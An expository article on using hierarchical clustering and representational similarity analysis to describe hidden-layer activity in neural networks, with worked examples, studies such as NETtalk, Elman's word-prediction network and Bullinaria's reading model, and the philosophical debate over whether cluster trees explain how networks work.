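# Cluster analysis and representational similarity analysis of neural networks

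## Hidden activity, distances and what an overview of processing would say

Cluster analysis and representational similarity analysis (RSA) are two methods for describing what an artificial neural network does between receiving an input and producing an output. In both, an analyst presents a set of inputs, records how active each internal unit becomes for each input, and works out which inputs produce similar activity. Researchers began applying cluster analysis to networks in this way in the 1980s. Neuroscientists introduced RSA in 2008 to relate brain recordings to behaviour and to computer models.

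Such methods are needed because examining an artificial network's numbers one at a time explains very little, even though anyone who has the network can read them all.

### Units, layers and weights

A network consists of simple processing units joined by connections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the standard arrangement, in which input units receive the material to process, output units carry the result, and one or more layers of hidden units lie between them. Each unit has an activation value, a number often between 0 and 1. Each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that determines how strongly one unit affects another.

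A unit's influence on another is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection, so a unit with an activation of 1 and a connection weight of 0.02 contributes 0.02. Each receiving unit adds up these contributions and applies an activation function to the total. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the example of a step function with a threshold of 0.65, so a total of 0.7 switches the unit fully on and a total of 0.2 leaves it at 0. Many networks instead use a smooth S-shaped function, which yields values in between.

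A training program sets the network's weights. It starts from random values, compares the network's output for each example with the desired output, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The examples specify only what the output units should do, so no designer has a record of what the hidden units end up doing.

### From an input to a point

The activation pattern of a layer is the list of activity values of all its units in response to one input. An imaginary network, network A, reads single letters and has a hidden layer of two units. The letter a sets the first hidden unit to 0.9 and the second to 0.1, so the pattern is (0.9, 0.1). The letter e gives (0.8, 0.3), t gives (0.1, 0.8) and d gives (0.4, 0.9).

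Each of these pairs can be plotted as a point on graph paper, with the first unit's activity on one axis and the second unit's on the other. The plot shows the layer's state space, which has one dimension per unit and in which every possible activation pattern is a point. Nobody can draw the hundred-dimensional state space of a layer with a hundred units, but the formula for the distance between two points stays the same. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each axis. For a and e, it is √(0.1² + 0.2²) = √0.05, or about 0.224.

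Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, explains why closeness in this space matters for the network's processing. The weights stay fixed after training, so any difference in what the next layer does must come from a difference in the pattern that reaches it. Nearby points are therefore similar inputs to the same calculation. Suppose an output unit in network A has weights of 2 and −2 from the two hidden units. Its total is 1.6 for a and 1.0 for e, but −1.4 for t and −1.0 for d. In general, the totals for two patterns can differ by at most the distance between the patterns times the length of the weight vector (here √8, about 2.83). For a and e, this limit is 0.63, and the actual gap is 0.6.

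Points that lie close together will be treated similarly at the next layer, at least if the onward weights are not so large that they magnify a small gap. But Shea grants that a network may also bring distant points together at the next layer. For example, an output unit with weights of 1 and 1 would receive a total of 1.0 for a and 0.9 for t, although these two letters lie farther apart than any others in the set. Distance therefore implies only that there is a difference for later layers to use.

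### A complete description that explains little

A network's architecture, weights and activation function together determine how it will respond to any input. Shea accepts this but denies that they explain how the network succeeds, because they are too specific to one network. Two networks with the same architecture, trained on the same examples to do the same task, usually end up with weights that have no obvious resemblance, because they started from different random values or were given the examples in a different order. If a list of weights explained one network's success, the other's success would need a different explanation, and neither explanation would identify what the two have in common. The list also doesn't explain why a trained network so often gives the right answer for inputs outside its training set, though it can be used to calculate the answer.

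Most units in one language model have no counterpart that does the same job in another, so the differences in the models' weights are more than a reordering of the same units. *Convergent Learning* (2015) had asked roughly whether one network's units could be reordered to match another's one-to-one. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five replications of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that differed in their random starting points. They ran 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through the models and correlated each unit's activity with that of every unit in the others to find its best match. As a baseline, they repeated the search after randomly mixing the units within each layer. In the medium-sized model, only 1,253 of 98,304 units had a best-match correlation more than 0.5 above the baseline. In the small model, about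 4% did.

That cut-off is a convention, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, and the share of units with counterparts depends considerably on it. In the small model, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) found counterparts for 11.3% of units at a cut-off of 0.4 and for 2.4% at 0.6. The few shared units may matter more than their number suggests. Setting their output to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while doing the same to all the others, about 95% of the network's units, barely changed them. This result is surprising and comes from one small model. If it holds up, matching units one by one would capture more of what a network does than the percentages imply.

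Even within a single network, reading unit by unit is also difficult because a unit often responds to several unrelated things, a property researchers call polysemanticity. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats an example from the image classifier ResNet50, in which one unit was highly active for pictures of lipstick and wild boars, and another for clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Language models have such units too. *DUNE* (2026) describes three from a small model in Google's Gemma family, one of which responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

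The usual explanation, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), is that the network has more features to represent than it has units, so several features share a unit. Sharing can also arise by accident in a network with more units than it needs. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number* stresses a more basic point from linear algebra, that the axes of a space have no special meaning. In a purely linear network, one could rotate all the points in a layer's state space, change the next set of weights to undo the rotation, and get exactly the same outputs, although every unit would now respond to something different. Real networks can't be rotated this freely because the activation function acts on each unit separately. This favours some axes over others, but not enough to make every unit respond to only one feature.

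Gurnee and colleagues found that the units shared across models usually had a clear interpretation, such as a unit that becomes active when the previous token contains a comma. But much of what a network represents about its input is distributed across a layer, with no single unit standing for it. NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text, represented vowels and consonants as two characteristic patterns of activity across all its hidden units, with no unit dedicated to either. Researchers studying much larger models have recently reached a similar view, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives distributed representation as a reason for analysing the activation space as a whole.

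### Between the task and the hardware

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system: what it computes, what procedure it uses, and what hardware carries out that procedure. In an artificial network, the units and weights count as the hardware, regardless of which chip runs the arithmetic.

Gurnee and colleagues adapt Marr's three levels to the comparison of networks, and their examples show that two networks can match at one level and differ at another. Two networks may make the same predictions but reach them by different steps, so one can ask whether every network that learns to sort a list has learned the same sorting algorithm. They also add a kind of similarity that Marr does not list separately, which is how similar the information is in two networks' internal representations. For example, two networks might both track a word's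 position in a text but use quite different units to do it.

We can describe a network at a level between its task and its hardware by stating what each stage groups together or tells apart, without listing the weights. We can call this a processing overview. For a network that pronounces text, the overview might be that the hidden layer separates vowels from consonants and the output layer then separates the individual sounds. This is more specific than a statement of the task, since a network could arrive at the same sounds after sorting the letters in some other way. It is still not a full procedure in Marr's sense, because it gives the intermediate results but omits the operations that lead from one to the next.

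Someone who only wants to know a network's output for a given input can run the network and doesn't need an overview of this kind. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, recommend a similar abstraction for studying brains, where nobody can yet predict how every neuron will respond. They concede that the abstraction might be unnecessary if such predictions were available. This concession applies more strongly to artificial networks, because anyone can get the predictions by running the network. The overview is still useful for answering Shea's question of what different networks share when they succeed at the same task.

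### The table of distances

Network A's four letters make six pairs. The same calculation that gave 0.224 for a and e gives 0.316 for t and d, 0.721 for e and d, 0.860 for e and t, 0.943 for a and d, and 1.063 for a and t. Set out as a table, the distances look like this:

| | a | e | t | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | 0.224 | 1.063 | 0.943 |
| **e** | 0.224 | 0 | 0.860 | 0.721 |
| **t** | 1.063 | 0.860 | 0 | 0.316 |
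| **d** | 0.943 | 0.721 | 0.316 | 0 |

This is a representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM. In the basic form defined in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, the inputs run along both sides in the same order, the diagonal is zero because each input is at no distance from itself, and the two halves mirror each other, so only the numbers on one side of the diagonal are needed. For n inputs there are n(n − 1)/2 of them, which is six for four letters and 4,950 for a hundred pictures.

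The two vowels lie close together, as do the two consonants, while the smallest distance between a vowel and a consonant (0.721) is more than twice the largest distance within either group. Without seeing the weights, a reader could conclude that this layer separates vowels from consonants for these four letters, which is one line of an overview of the network's processing.

Kriegeskorte and Kievit call the whole arrangement of distances in a layer its representational geometry, and they point out that it contains more information than whether two classes are separable. Vowels and consonants would be just as separable in a network that gave a and e identical patterns, but no later layer could tell those two vowels apart. In network A their patterns are 0.224 apart, so a later layer could still distinguish them.

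The table depends on the analyst's choice of inputs and distance measure. An RDM of four letters gives no information about the other twenty-two. A popular alternative to Euclidean distance is 1 minus the correlation between two patterns, which ignores the overall level of activity. It would be a poor choice for network A, because with only two units a correlation can only be 1 or −1. The distance within each pair of like letters would fall to 0, and every other distance would be 2. The table would no longer show the difference between a and e, although it exists in the network.

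The RDM leaves out the units altogether. A layer of 500 units would also produce a four-by-four table for these four letters, which makes the table useful for comparing systems. Comparing two systems activity value by activity value is harder because the units of one have no known partners in the other, and a one-to-one pairing is impossible if the layers differ in size. This is called the correspondence problem. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), the paper that introduced RSA, raised it for neuroscientists who test a network model against brain data and must first decide which unit of the model goes with which neuron or voxel (a small block of tissue in a brain scan). Kriegeskorte and Kievit note that finding such a mapping is difficult and generally requires a separate set of experimental data.

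Distances make the mapping unnecessary. If we swap the two hidden units of network A, so that a becomes (0.1, 0.9) and e becomes (0.3, 0.8), every entry in the table stays the same. Rotating the whole space doesn't change the entries either. But this also means that nobody can work out from the table what any particular unit did.

Hierarchical clustering and RSA both start from this table of distances. Clustering groups the inputs by joining the closest ones first, while RSA compares the table with another for the same inputs, which may come from a different layer, a different network or a brain. Neither method takes any further measurement from the layer, so they can only reveal information about it that is already in the distances.

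## How clustering hidden activations revealed categories a network had learned

Hierarchical clustering turns a layer's table of distances into a tree. The agglomerative form starts with each input in its own group and repeatedly joins the two closest groups until only one remains. This takes n − 1 joins for n inputs.

In network A, the smallest distance is 0.224, between a and e, so these letters join first. The next step requires a rule for the distance between groups, because the table gives only distances between single letters. Complete linkage uses the distance between the two members that are farthest apart. The distance from the group {a, e} is therefore 1.063 to t, measured from a, and 0.943 to d. Both exceed the 0.316 between t and d, so t and d join second. The two remaining groups join at 1.063, the distance between a and t. A tree diagram lists the letters along one edge and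 shows each join as a bracket at the height of the joining distance. Network A's tree has two low brackets, one over the vowels and one over the consonants, and a much higher one connecting them.

Single linkage instead uses the distance between the two nearest members, and average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs with one member from each group. Either rule gives network A the same groups, with the last join at 0.721 for single linkage and 0.897 for average linkage.

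The choice of linkage matters more when the points don't form distinct groups. Suppose a layer has one unit, and four inputs set it to 0.10, 0.20, 0.31 and 0.43, which are almost evenly spaced. Single linkage joins the first two at a distance of 0.10, then adds the third at 0.11 and the fourth at 0.12, so the tree looks like a staircase. Complete linkage also starts by joining the first two, but the third point is 0.21 from the far member of that pair and only 0.12 from the fourth point. The third and fourth therefore form a second pair, and the two pairs join at 0.33.

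| Linkage | Heights of the joins in network A | Heights of the joins in the evenly spaced row |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.224, 0.316, 0.721 | 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 |
| Average | 0.224, 0.316, 0.897 | 0.10, 0.12, 0.22 |
| Complete | 0.224, 0.316, 1.063 | 0.10, 0.12, 0.33 |

Agglomerative clustering builds a full tree from any data, even random numbers, so the existence of a tree is not evidence of categories. For example, someone who saw only the complete-linkage tree for the row would think the row contained two clear groups. The evidence has to come from which items share a branch, how far apart the joins are, and whether the same branches appear under other conditions.

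### NETtalk

The best-known early use of the method is on NETtalk, the network described in Sejnowski and Rosenberg's *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987). NETtalk learned to convert strings of letters into phonemes (the elementary sounds of speech). The text moves through a window seven letters wide, and the network has to give the phoneme for the middle letter. It needs the three letters on either side as context because the same letter can sound different in different English words. For example, the a is long in "brave" and "gave" but short in "have".

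Each of the seven positions has its own group of 29 input units, one for each letter and three for punctuation and word boundaries. These 203 units feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units. Of the output units, 21 stand for features of articulation, such as voicing or vowel height, and the other five mark stress and syllable boundaries. The network has 18,629 weights. For the analysis, Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained it on the 1,000 most common words of a pocket dictionary until it got 95% of the phonemes right.

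Each input strongly activated about a fifth of the hidden units and left most of the others almost inactive. Sejnowski and Rosenberg suspected that the layer was organised mainly by letter-to-sound correspondences. Each correspondence pairs a letter with one of its sounds, so the hard c and the soft c count as two. For each correspondence, they averaged the hidden patterns from all its occurrences in the training words. This gave 79 vectors of 80 numbers each, which they clustered using Euclidean distance and complete linkage.

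The tree separated vowels from consonants completely. The vowels grouped next by letter, with different sounds of the same letter close together. The consonants followed a mixed scheme that depended more on how similar they sounded.

The training set-up may account for part of this result. Sejnowski and Rosenberg chose the articulatory features, and vowels have some, such as height, that ordinary consonants lack. The desired outputs for vowels were therefore already similar, which may well have led the hidden layer to form similar patterns for them. The letter a also activates the same input unit in the middle of the window whichever sound it represents. It is harder to explain from the coding alone why the letter matters more for vowels and the sound more for consonants, and this contrast is probably the most informative part of the tree.

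NETtalk's behaviour fits the main division, between vowels and consonants. While learning from a transcript of a first-grader's speech, the network distinguished vowels from consonants early on, but it used one vowel sound for all vowels and one consonant sound for all consonants, so its output sounded like babbling. When a well-trained network made mistakes, it often substituted a similar sound, such as the "th" of "these" for that of "thesis", and it rarely confused a vowel with a consonant.

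Sejnowski and Rosenberg then repeated the clustering on three networks that had started from different random weights. The trained weights were completely different, and the researchers couldn't match units across networks by function. Yet the three trees had the same hierarchies, apart from some details. They concluded that one should look for what such networks have in common "at the level of functional groupings of cells" rather than in single units or connections. They suggested that the same might be true of the brain, in which case a detailed map of the connections between neurons might reveal little about function.

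The sample was only three networks, all with the same architecture and output features, and Sejnowski and Rosenberg gave no figure for how closely the trees agreed. Still, the random starting weights are unlikely to have produced the same hierarchy three times by accident, so the tree is much more credible than if it came from a single run.

### Predicting the next word

In NETtalk, the output features made some phonemes resemble others from the outset. Elman (1990) avoided this by representing each word as a list of 31 digits, with a 1 in a different position for each word and 0s everywhere else. Any two words were therefore the same distance apart, √2, at both the input and the output, so the code made "cat" no more similar to "mouse" than to "smash".

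His network read one word at a time and had to predict the next. It had 31 input units, 150 hidden units, 31 output units and 150 context units. After each word, the context units copied the hidden layer's activity and fed it back to the hidden layer along with the next word. The hidden pattern for a word thus depended on both the word and the words before it.

A program generated the training text by filling in templates, such as a human noun followed by an eating verb and a food noun. From 29 words it made 10,000 sentences of two or three words each, about 27,500 words in total, and ran them together without markers between them. The network went through this text six times. Several words can follow most sentence beginnings, so the network could not predict each word exactly. Elman therefore compared its output with the actual frequencies of the possible next words. The mean cosine between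 the two lists of numbers was 0.916, where 1 would mean they were proportional.

To examine the hidden layer, Elman fixed the weights, ran the text through the network again and saved the hidden pattern at every word. He then averaged each word's patterns across contexts and clustered the resulting 29 vectors. The tree split first into verbs and nouns. The verbs divided into those that require a direct object, those that never take one and those that take one optionally. The nouns divided into animates and inanimates, the animates into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. The inanimates included a group of breakable things and a group of foods.

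Elman chose the names for these groups. The network had no information about what breaks or what people eat, and he pointed out that it has no access to the content of the categories. In this corpus, a word counts as breakable if it appears after "smash" or "break". He also cited the psychologist Jay McClelland's comparison of the network's task to learning a language by listening to the radio.

Elman also reported a warning from Tony Plate that the averaging might produce the categories. The hidden pattern for a word depends partly on the preceding words, and words of the same category tend to follow the same kinds of words. Their averages would therefore be similar even in a network that had learned nothing. As a check, Elman clustered all roughly 27,500 individual patterns. The tree was too big to draw, but the numerical results indicated the same upper structure. Each word's branch divided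 further into its separate occurrences, none of which fell into another word's branch.

This check makes it unlikely that the averaging produced the tree. But it does not show how much of the structure came from training, because even an untrained recurrent network's hidden activations depend on earlier words. Clustering the same network's activations before training would have tested the effect of training more directly.

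In a further experiment, Elman replaced "man" throughout a new set of sentences with an invented word, "zog", whose code the network had never encountered, and ran the sentences through the network without further training. In the new tree, "zog" stood in the same relation to the other words as "man" had before. He compared this to a language learner guessing a new word's meaning from its position in a sentence. The result is also relevant to Plate's warning, because the network had learned nothing about the code for "zog". The word's place in the tree must therefore have come from the words before it.

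Clustering the individual occurrences also revealed patterns that averaging had hidden. Within the branches for "boy" and "girl", occurrences at the start of a sentence mostly grouped together, as did those at the end, which grouped further by the preceding words. The occurrences of "boy" were arranged relative to one another much as the occurrences of "girl" were. Elman took this as a way for a network to represent both a word and its particular uses without a separate label for each use.

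Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, found something similar in a network like Elman's that had learned strings of symbols from an artificial grammar. Cluster analysis indicated that its hidden patterns held information about the entire path taken through the grammar, to the extent that the path was relevant for predicting the next symbol.

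For networks that process sequences over time, however, a cluster tree shows which internal states resemble each other but not the order in which they occur. Elman noted this and was already turning to principal components analysis to follow the network's path from state to state.

### Family relations and whole sentences

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, could read learned categories from the weights, without clustering, because his network was small. It learned facts about two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each and the same structure. Its input was a person and one of 12 relationships. Given Colin and "aunt", for example, it had to activate the output units for all of Colin's aunts. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts. It got all four of the remaining facts right in one run and three in another.

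Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, and these units fed only six hidden units, so Hinton could draw the weights from every person to each hidden unit. One hidden unit mainly distinguished the English from the Italians. Another encoded the generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. None of these features was explicit in the inputs. No hidden unit encoded the person's sex, probably because the relationship alone determined the sex of the answer.

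The example also shows a limitation of trees, which have to nest categories even when they cut across one another. Nationality, generation and family branch do this, since each nationality includes every generation and both branches. A tree that divided the people by generation and then by branch would have to repeat the division by branch within every generation. Because most of the units ignored nationality, each English person had nearly the same pattern as the corresponding Italian. A tree of the 24 patterns would probably join these pairs early and leave the distinction between the nationalities scattered over its lowest joins, although it is a single, simple distinction in the weights.

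Pollack extended the approach from words to larger structures. His recursive auto-associative memory trains a compressor and a reconstructor together. To store a sentence, the compressor combines the code for the words so far with the next word into a new code of fixed length. The reconstructor has to recover the previous code and the added word from the new one. It can then recover a whole sentence step by step, so one activation pattern must contain all of the words and their order.

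In a later case study of this architecture, *Recursive Auto-Associative Memory (RAAM)*, 30 hidden units encoded each sentence. The training set, much like Elman's, consisted of 100 short sentences built from 15 nouns and 11 verbs. The clustering procedure was the same as for words, but the tree grouped the codes for the 100 sentences, each a point in a 30-dimensional state space.

### What the analyst decides

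The clustering procedure itself is mechanical, but an analyst has to make several choices before and after running it.

The choice of inputs limits what can appear. Elman's tree could only contain the distinctions that his 29 words and his templates allowed.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged the activations by letter-to-sound correspondence to test the idea that correspondences organise the layer. If they had averaged by letter alone, the hard and soft c would have merged into one point, and no tree could have separated them. But since every point in the resulting tree is a correspondence, the tree can show how correspondences relate to one another, but not whether they, rather than something else, organise the layer. Plate's warning also applies to some extent, because vowel letters often have consonants as neighbours, so the averaged contexts of two vowels resemble each other before the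 network learns anything.

The distance measure and the linkage rule determine the order and height of the joins. For network A, the sum of absolute differences gives the same tree as Euclidean distance, with joins at 0.3, 0.4 and 1.5. Correlation distance would not distinguish a from e. A grouping that appears under several reasonable measures is less likely to be a product of any one of them.

Getting categories from a tree requires cutting it at some height. In network A, under complete linkage, a cut anywhere between 0.316 and 1.063 gives vowels and consonants, while a cut between 0.224 and 0.316 gives three groups, with t and d apart. People often cut where there is a wide gap between successive joins, but complete linkage also left a gap between 0.12 and 0.33 in the evenly spaced row, which had no clusters. A useful precaution is to scramble the activity values, build trees from the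 scrambled data and see whether their gaps are just as wide. Elman called his hierarchy "soft" because some categories lay far apart and others had indistinct borders, which a single cut doesn't represent well.

### Several methods on one network

Bullinaria's *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud* (1994) applied clustering and several alternatives to the same hidden layer. The network was a modified NETtalk with a 13-letter window and 300 hidden units. It learned to pronounce all 2,998 of its one-syllable training words and correctly pronounced 98.8% of a standard set of 166 invented words.

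Bullinaria first averaged the hidden patterns for each of 65 letter-to-phoneme mappings and clustered the averages. Vowels, consonants and silent letters formed separate groups, and the results were similar when he measured distance by absolute differences. This helps address the doubt about NETtalk's output features, because Bullinaria's network had a separate output unit for each phoneme. The vowels grouped together even though the desired outputs for two vowels were no more alike than those for a vowel and a consonant.

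He then clustered individual words containing the letter i, and the tree only partly matched the network's behaviour. The network correctly gave "pint" a long i and "tint" a short one, but the tree grouped "pint" with "tint", and "give" with "gibe". The long-i words "bind", "find", "kind" and "mind" sat together in what seemed to be the short-i branch. Bullinaria explains that each output unit responds to position along one particular direction in the hidden layer's space, not to Euclidean distance, so two points can be close overall but differ in that direction. He added that clustering made little sense because all the distances were similar, with a mean of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 0.8 for the words. When distances are this similar, small changes can alter which points join first.

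Principal components analysis replaces the layer's axes with new ones. The first follows the direction in which the points vary most, and each later axis follows the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. An analyst can then plot the points on just the first two or three axes. In network A, the first component accounts for about 95% of the variance and places the vowels at one end and the consonants at the other, so one axis is enough to show the distinction. In Bullinaria's network, the first three components accounted for only 9.6%, 7.8% and 6.7% of the variance, and plots of them gave a very poor picture of how the points were arranged. He had used about ten times as many hidden units as the task needed, to make the network resistant to damage, and this had spread the variance over many directions.

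Multidimensional scaling places the points on a flat plot and moves them step by step until the ranking of the distances between them matches the ranking in the full state space as closely as possible. For the 65 averages, distances on the plot had a correlation of 0.82 with the original distances, compared with 0.56 for the first two principal components. The plot also helped explain oddities in the tree, such as why the k pronounced as /k/ had joined the silent letters. With more points, the match got worse, and words that were neighbours in the tree often landed far apart on the plot. Bullinaria thought it dangerous to draw detailed conclusions from such plots, because one can't tell which distances the flattening has distorted.

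Unlike these methods, discriminant analysis requires the analyst to supply the groups in advance. It looks for a direction along which the groups are far apart compared with the spread within them. Bullinaria applied it to words with long and short i and measured the separation as the share of the variance that was between the groups, where 1 is perfect. The score for 160 words was 1.0000, but it was also 1.0000 when he assigned the same words to two groups at random. With so few points in 300 dimensions, there is a direction that separates almost any two groups.

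With all 511 long-i and short-i words in the training set, the true groups scored 0.98 and random groups 0.61, but the direction failed to classify new invented words that the network pronounced correctly. When he generated 14,766 real and invented words to define the boundary better, the two groups overlapped considerably. Another procedure found a direction that classified all of them correctly. But the words nearest the boundary along that direction were not the ones for which the network's output was borderline, and the same procedure could separate the training words into random groups. Finding a direction that separates two categories is therefore weak evidence that the network separates them that way.

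Bullinaria preferred to use the network's own output weights. Multiplying a hidden pattern by the weights leading to the unit for the long i, and adjusting for that unit's threshold, gives the unit's total input before its activation function is applied. Plotting this total against the total for the short i shows exactly how the network distinguishes the two sounds. Irregular words such as "pint" and the verb "live" lay on the correct side of the boundary but close to it. He judged this the best view of his model and considered clustering, principal components, multidimensional scaling and discriminant analysis unreliable for it.

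The judgement seems right if the question is which phoneme the network will produce. As he acknowledged, it depends on a simple architecture in which the weights from a single hidden layer lead straight to the outputs. An early layer of a deep network has no such weights. Output projections also leave out any similarity among the words that doesn't affect the output totals, and an analyst may want to see that similarity.

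Bullinaria's damage experiments suggest that the tree was less misleading about "pint" than he claimed. He damaged the network in six ways, including shrinking all the weights, adding noise to them and removing hidden units. In five of the six, the words nearest a boundary tended to cross it first. These were mostly uncommon irregular words, and slight damage tended to make the network pronounce them regularly, as if "pint" rhymed with "tint". People with surface dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain injury, make the same kind of error. The intact network pronounced "pint" and "tint" differently, but their hidden patterns were close enough for modest damage to remove that difference.

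## Whether a cluster description explains how a network works

The cluster tree for Bullinaria's reading network placed "pint" next to "tint", although the network pronounced the two words differently. So a tree can correctly describe the distances between a layer's activation patterns without showing how the network gets its answers. From the early 1990s, philosophers disagreed about whether the groups in such trees are part of how a network works or only reflect the data it learned from.

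### A theory that comes after the system

Classical cognitive science treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols by rules, and it usually works down through Marr's three levels. The theorist works out what the task requires, then designs a procedure, and finally asks what hardware could carry it out. In Noam Chomsky's linguistics, the standard example, the linguist first works out the rules that determine which strings of words are sentences, and later asks how a speaker's mind applies them.

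Clark (1990), in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, calls the theory at the start of this process a competence model. It describes the abstract structure of a solution as well as the right answers. But it leaves the exact algorithm open, so it covers all procedures that share this structure. For example, "multiply by each digit separately and add up the results" covers both starting with the last digit and starting with the first. Classical researchers expect a system's processing to depend on knowledge of the competence theory, which the system may hold explicitly or only tacitly. If they are right, the theory explains why the system succeeds.

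Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, start without such a theory. They collect examples, train a network, and may end up with a system that works for reasons nobody can state. Green (1994), a psychologist reviewing Clark's book *Associative Engines* (1993), mentions a common complaint that even a network that simulated all human behaviour would do little to explain it.

In the book, Clark accepts that the explanation is still missing at this stage but argues that it can come last. The researcher starts with the observed behaviour, goes straight to the bottom of Marr's levels by training a network to reproduce it, and then works back up, using cluster analysis and principal components analysis to find abstract principles that describe what the network does. Classical researchers go through the levels in the opposite order. *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*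 (Thornton, 1994) quotes Clark's conclusion that a fully interpreted cluster analysis is "the nearest connectionist analogue to a classical competence theory".

Comparing a cluster description to a competence model is reasonable in two respects. A tree with labelled branches, like a competence model, is more specific than a statement of the task and less specific than a list of weights. Both can also describe a class of systems, as the NETtalk tree did for three networks with unrelated weights.

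However, a grammar contains both categories and rules for combining them, while a tree contains only categories, so the tree provides at best the terms of a competence theory. Elman's tree, for example, separates nouns from verbs but doesn't show that a verb may follow a noun. Even Thornton, in a sympathetic account of the early hopes for cluster analysis, claims only that the method indicated what form the terms in a network's tacit rules might take.

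It is also unclear whether the network uses the categories. Clark contrasts two views of how a classical theory might relate to a network. On the "Newtonian" view, which he takes from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, the theory describes an idealised part of the network's behaviour, but the network does not embody the theory or use it to produce that behaviour. On the "rogue" view, there are two systems, or two aspects of one system, and one of them does embody the theory. As on the Newtonian view, a cluster tree may fit a network's behaviour without identifying anything the network uses.

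According to Green, Clark warned against treating the statistical analyses as the real explanation of how a network works, mainly because they leave out important facts about how such systems change over time. Elman had similar reservations about using cluster trees for networks that process sequences.

Green himself objects that the reversed order assumes the bottom level is a network, and he asks why anyone but a partisan would assume this. The objection is serious if the aim is to explain human thought. Another review of the book, *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (Stich, 1994), cites comparisons in which classical pattern-recognition programs were about as accurate as networks and learned much faster. A network's success at a task is therefore weak evidence that people do it with something similar. But the objection doesn't apply when the aim is to explain an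 artificial network, because its bottom level is a network by construction.

Stich's main complaint, that Clark makes claims about representation in almost every chapter but never says what he means by the word, is harder to avoid. This leaves open which parts of a network represent something, what they represent, and when, if ever, a network misrepresents an input. It is also unclear when representation begins, since hidden patterns change gradually during training. Without answers to such questions, "vowel cluster" is only a label an analyst has attached to some points.

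### The same categories from word counts

Thornton objects that the categories in the tree can be found without a network. He bases this on experiments by two Edinburgh researchers who clustered words by their neighbours in ordinary text.

Finch and Chater (1992), in *Bootstrapping Syntactic Categories*, started from a linguists' test that puts two words in the same category if one can replace the other wherever it occurs. To turn this into a calculation, they took 40 million words from internet newsgroups and counted the neighbours of the 1,000 most common words. They looked at the two positions before each word and the two after, and counted only neighbours that were among the 150 most common words. For "dog", one count would be the number of times "the" came immediately before it. Each word thus had 4 × 150 = 600 counts.

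To compare two words, they ranked the counts for each and correlated the rankings. A rare word and a common one with the same pattern of neighbours therefore count as similar. The words most similar to "I" included "we", "they", "he" and "she", but also "doesn't" and "didn't". Hierarchical clustering then produced a tree with large branches for nouns, verbs, adjectives, prepositions and so on. Smaller branches grouped countries, numbers, computer terms, and near-synonyms such as "thus" and "therefore".

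Finch and Chater labelled each branch with its predominant category and found that fewer than 5% of the words were in the wrong place, excluding a few items without a clear category, such as single letters. The result is somewhat inflated because they chose rank correlation for producing trees that agreed with standard linguistics. Still, the counts must contain information about word categories, or no measure could have extracted it. Redington, Chater and Finch also found that a simple analysis of this kind was highly informative about word categories in adult speech from CHILDES, a database of conversations with children.

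The objection also applies to NETtalk. When Finch and Chater described letters by their neighbouring letters and sorted them into two groups, the groups were exactly the vowels and the consonants. The main division in NETtalk's tree can therefore be found from English spelling alone.

Elman's network had learned from artificial sentences, so its tree can't be compared directly with the newsgroup tree. But Finch and Chater cite separate work in which clustering simple word-pair counts from a network's training text gave groups as good as those from its hidden layer. They concluded that it was unclear how much statistical analysis the network was doing to find the categories.

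Thornton further argues that if the hidden layer's categories match those from the counts, the network is sampling these statistics. Since this describes what the network computes without mentioning units or weights, he considers it unimportant that the system is a network. He concludes that cluster analyses such as Elman's primarily reflect the statistics of the network's training environment. He admits that the evidence covers one domain and one type of network, but sees no reason in principle why similar regularities should not underlie all concepts. An analyst could count longer sequences or sequences with gaps, or replace words with their classes and count again.

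Finch and Chater had already tried this last step. They replaced each word in the text with a code for its class, so that "the women" and "most data" became the same pair of codes, and then clustered the short sequences by their neighbours. Determiner–noun sequences clustered with determiner–adjective–noun sequences, forming a group that roughly matches the linguist's noun phrase. Counting and clustering got closer to the rules of a grammar than Elman's tree did, which is a difficulty for Clark's claim that cluster analysis of networks leads upwards to a competence theory.

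But the hidden-layer tree can still describe the network as well as the data. Newsgroup text alone can't show what any network computes. Thornton can say that Elman's network samples word statistics only because someone clustered its hidden patterns and found a match, so his argument uses the tree as evidence about the network. Similarly, the height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on the air, but the way the mercury responds to temperature is a property of the thermometer.

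The data also don't determine the tree. Suppose one network learns to sort the letters a, e, t and d into vowels and consonants, while another learns to separate the first four letters of the alphabet from the rest. The second would probably group a with d, and e with t, even though the letters came from the same text. Thornton could reply that the desired outputs are part of the training environment.

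This reply is harder to apply to a later experiment by Elman, which Stich describes. A network failed to learn a problem when all its memory units were available from the start, but learned it when they became available gradually. Because the change was to the network, not to the statistics of the text, an analyst who only counted words could not tell the successful network from the unsuccessful one. Shea adds, citing Elman and Clark, that a hidden layer's failure to form clusters can explain why a network fails on new inputs.

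Thornton's argument does show that a baseline is needed. If word counts produce the same tree as the hidden layer, the tree is no evidence that the network extracted anything beyond those counts. An analyst should therefore first build a tree from the data, then look for differences between it and the hidden layer's tree. The hidden layer's tree doesn't show that the network uses the categories either, because the layer could carry traces of neighbouring words that later layers ignore.

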